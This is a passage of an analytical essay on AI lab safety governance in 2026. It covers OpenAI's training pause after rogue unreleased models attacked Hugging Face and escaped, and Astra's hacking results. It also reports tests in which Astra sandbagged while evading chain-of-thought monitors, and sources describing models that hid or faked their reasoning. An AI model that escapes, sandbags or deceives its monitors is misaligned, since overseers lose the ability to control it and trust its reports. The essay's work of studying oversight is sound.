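The breach had probably made leaders more willing to listen. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the breach, but said it had made them more urgent. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (杨), a Chinese report on the announcement, gives Altman's explanation that no single event had decided the matter. Researchers had seen capabilities grow faster than they expected, along with varying degrees of misalignment. Pachocki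 admitted that OpenAI had underestimated the system that attacked Hugging Face and so had not applied monitoring tools it already had.

On 25 July, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its finding, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported outsiders' related concern that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. But they were judging the models behind the breach, which did not include Astra. Fear of losing staff may also have mattered. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, safety staff had some leverage of their own.

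A later outside test could have weakened the case for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the security company Irregular, which gave Astra 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, and found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

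OpenAI's internal experts got more alarming results when they gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, without suggesting how. After 29 hours, it broke into a version that lacked some protections. It took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In another 12-hour test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system.

The Critical threshold concerns hardened systems, so an executive who wanted a lower rating could have cited Irregular's result. The two tests weren't equivalent, because Irregular worked without public internet access, while the internal experts let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI relied on its own staff's more worrying result. Astra might have received a lower rating if OpenAI's leaders had trusted outsiders more than their own experts.

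### Restarting, and the board's delays

Safety staff had a clearer rule for when OpenAI should slow down than for when it could speed up again. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level and had not done so. The company therefore had to work out what counted as adequate protection while the training run was paused. It restarted the run two days after METR published its report on the breach, and METR had not been able to judge whether the repairs were adequate. An outside check of the new requirements would probably have been most useful at that point.

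The slowdown did give safety staff more power over future runs. OpenAI says the most serious monitoring alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That lets them act before an executive has weighed the downsides of pausing. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) notes that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training again.

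Astra may not have been the first model that OpenAI's internal checks delayed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a model many other times. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes this testimony, objects that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in. Nothing in the testimony suggests that an outside finding prompted any of these requests, though one could have, and that would be the kind of leverage missing from the public record.

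### A shared warning about Astra's reasoning

Less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI released Astra despite evidence from its own researchers and the UK AI Security Institute that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The institute found that Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning, compared with under four minutes for the previous model. Astra also followed instructions about what its chain of thought could or couldn't contain 93% of the time, up from 48%. The institute concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it had little time and did not test whether Astra would succeed.

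In a test, OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor reading only Astra's chain of thought caught it less than 11% of the time, though the same monitor had caught the previous model almost every time. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model chose to underperform secretly.

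OpenAI's leaders published these findings on launch day and argued that other evidence outweighed them. Most of the bad results came from tests that instructed the model to hide something. In ordinary tests, Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and a monitor that also had access to its actions detected every attack in one experiment. OpenAI also added monitoring for customers' use of the model. The argument is serious but has a gap, because the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring also missed most of the deliberate underperformance.

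This case challenges the claim that external evaluators give internal safety teams leverage. Before the release, OpenAI received outside evidence that agreed with its internal evidence, and it went ahead anyway. Nobody has shown that safety staff asked for a longer delay, so leaders may not have overruled them. But the case shows that leaders can believe both the safety staff and the external evaluators and still launch. Korbak, who had studied this problem at OpenAI, was among the three researchers the company dismissed a month later.

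### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Six months before OpenAI acted on its framework, Anthropic had abandoned its own general commitment to pause. The revised RSP of February 2026 argues that the world could end up "less safe" if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while less careful rivals went ahead. Karnofsky's more practical reason was that the old rule had put pressure on staff to find models safe.

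Both reasons have some force. A careful company can't protect anyone from a competitor's model by stopping its own research, and a rule that makes people afraid to find a danger can make tests worse. But the argument about competitors has no obvious stopping point, because some rival will nearly always be willing to go ahead. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) warned in March that executives' fear of losing the lead can push them into decisions they would otherwise avoid. The critic who recalled employees calling the old commitment binding also had a point, because dropping it makes other voluntary promises harder to trust.

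OpenAI's slowdown slightly weakens Anthropic's case. OpenAI paused alone, restarted within weeks and still released the most capable model it had ever made widely available. This is weaker evidence about a year-long pause, which could harm a company much more.

By August, the two companies had reversed positions. Axios reported that just as OpenAI was announcing a pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report in which it argued that its safeguards made one unnecessary. Anthropic also described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called it an exploratory version that it had never meant to release. Its unreleased status therefore isn't evidence that anyone had blocked a launch.

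Amodei's November pause on releases shows that Anthropic's leaders can hold back without a rule that forces them to. But the old rule would also have helped when they didn't want to hold back. Without it, a researcher who wants a delay usually has to argue that stopping would do more good than harm. That depends on what OpenAI and Google are likely to do, which can't be learned from an outside test of Claude.

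### Leaving for METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) presented their moves as part of a growing series of warnings from inside the companies, after Coxon's resignation.

Benton explains his decision in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building, but that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. They feel they can either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton doesn't accuse Anthropic's leaders of ignoring a particular finding.

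On this account, the people in charge already believe the warnings. Fortune (2026) reported a similar claim in covering Coxon's resignation, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is broadly true, safety staff don't need METR to convince their bosses that AI is dangerous, although staff and bosses may still disagree about a particular model.

Benton hopes METR can influence people outside the companies instead. He doubts that governments will have the will to restrain AI while outsiders can't see how capable the best models are, and says that companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust lawsuits. He wants to change the companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. This is a sensible reason to join METR, but it is a different plan from strengthening his former colleagues.

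Benton's move to METR both helps and hurts his former colleagues at Anthropic. METR gains someone who knows how a safety team at a leading company works and which questions the company's official documents are likely to leave out. Anthropic loses someone who could have explained METR's findings to its leaders. If METR puts Benton on its Anthropic work, executives may say that a critical report reflects a former employee's views. METR could avoid this by having him assess other companies first.

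Besides Heidecke and Achiam, the senior people Axios lists as leaving OpenAI in 2026 include Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Agarwal had been running the Safety Advisory Group in the spring of 2025. Axios doesn't establish why each of them left, so it would be wrong to assume they all left because they had lost an argument. But whatever their reasons, an evaluator who had dealt with them would have to start again with someone else.

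### What employees told Axios in November

Staff at frontier labs were still worried after several months of pauses and new outside assessments. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the monitors.

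Many employees no longer thought their companies could release such models safely. Some believed that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models feared that leaders would put profits first. These complaints call for different responses, because an executive who doesn't grasp the danger needs better evidence, while one who understands it but wants the revenue needs a reason to accept the cost.

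The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people aren't enough to show what most employees think. But the companies didn't deny that the models were hard to control. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Amodei announced his pause on releases six days later. The timing suggests that employees' concerns may have contributed, but Anthropic's leaders had been expressing similar concerns for months.

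Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports this, since unreleased models carried it out. Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher, told reporters in September that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that some ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, according to Gioino.

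If companies keep their best models to themselves, a pre-deployment test may never happen, because there will be no public release to test for. Safety staff would then depend on embedded assessors and on tests like METR's study of agents inside four companies. OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models would become much more important.

### Which of these failures can outside testing remedy?

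Outside testing is most useful when leaders don't believe the safety team's findings. If an executive thinks the team's test is unrealistic, an evaluator can run a better one. If staff have misread the evidence, as they did before the Hugging Face breach, an outsider reading the same records may understand it sooner. The evaluator needs access while the model is still in training or internal use. The evaluator's result can also be milder than the team's own, as Irregular's was.

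Before requesting a test, staff can ask the executive what result would justify a delay, to find out whether disbelief is the problem. If the executive names one, staff can reasonably hold them to it. If no plausible result would justify a delay, the company should use the evaluator's time for something else.

When leaders believe a finding but give something else more weight, another test of the same model will rarely help. The shared warning about Astra is an example. Publicity can still make it harder for them to go ahead, and a written threshold can take some of the choice away from them. OpenAI's threshold did this in August, based mainly on evidence from OpenAI's own staff.

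Outside evaluators could also ease companies' fear of competitors by checking several companies at once. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone would be much weaker if METR could confirm that OpenAI and Google had paused too. Pachocki told reporters in August that companies and countries needed to start building tools for this kind of coordination. The idea is plausible, since METR has already assessed four companies in the same period. But that exercise let any company withdraw silently, and an agreement to pause would need to require that withdrawals be disclosed.

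Outside testing helps least when the employees who could act on its findings have left. An evaluator can tell a new head of safety what the last one promised, and Transluce can take an unresolved problem to OpenAI's board committee. But neither can replace an employee who hears about a changed launch date the same day and knows which test it will cut short. Evaluators can at least write contracts that make the head of safety responsible for open findings, whoever holds the job, and require the company to name a successor when that person leaves.
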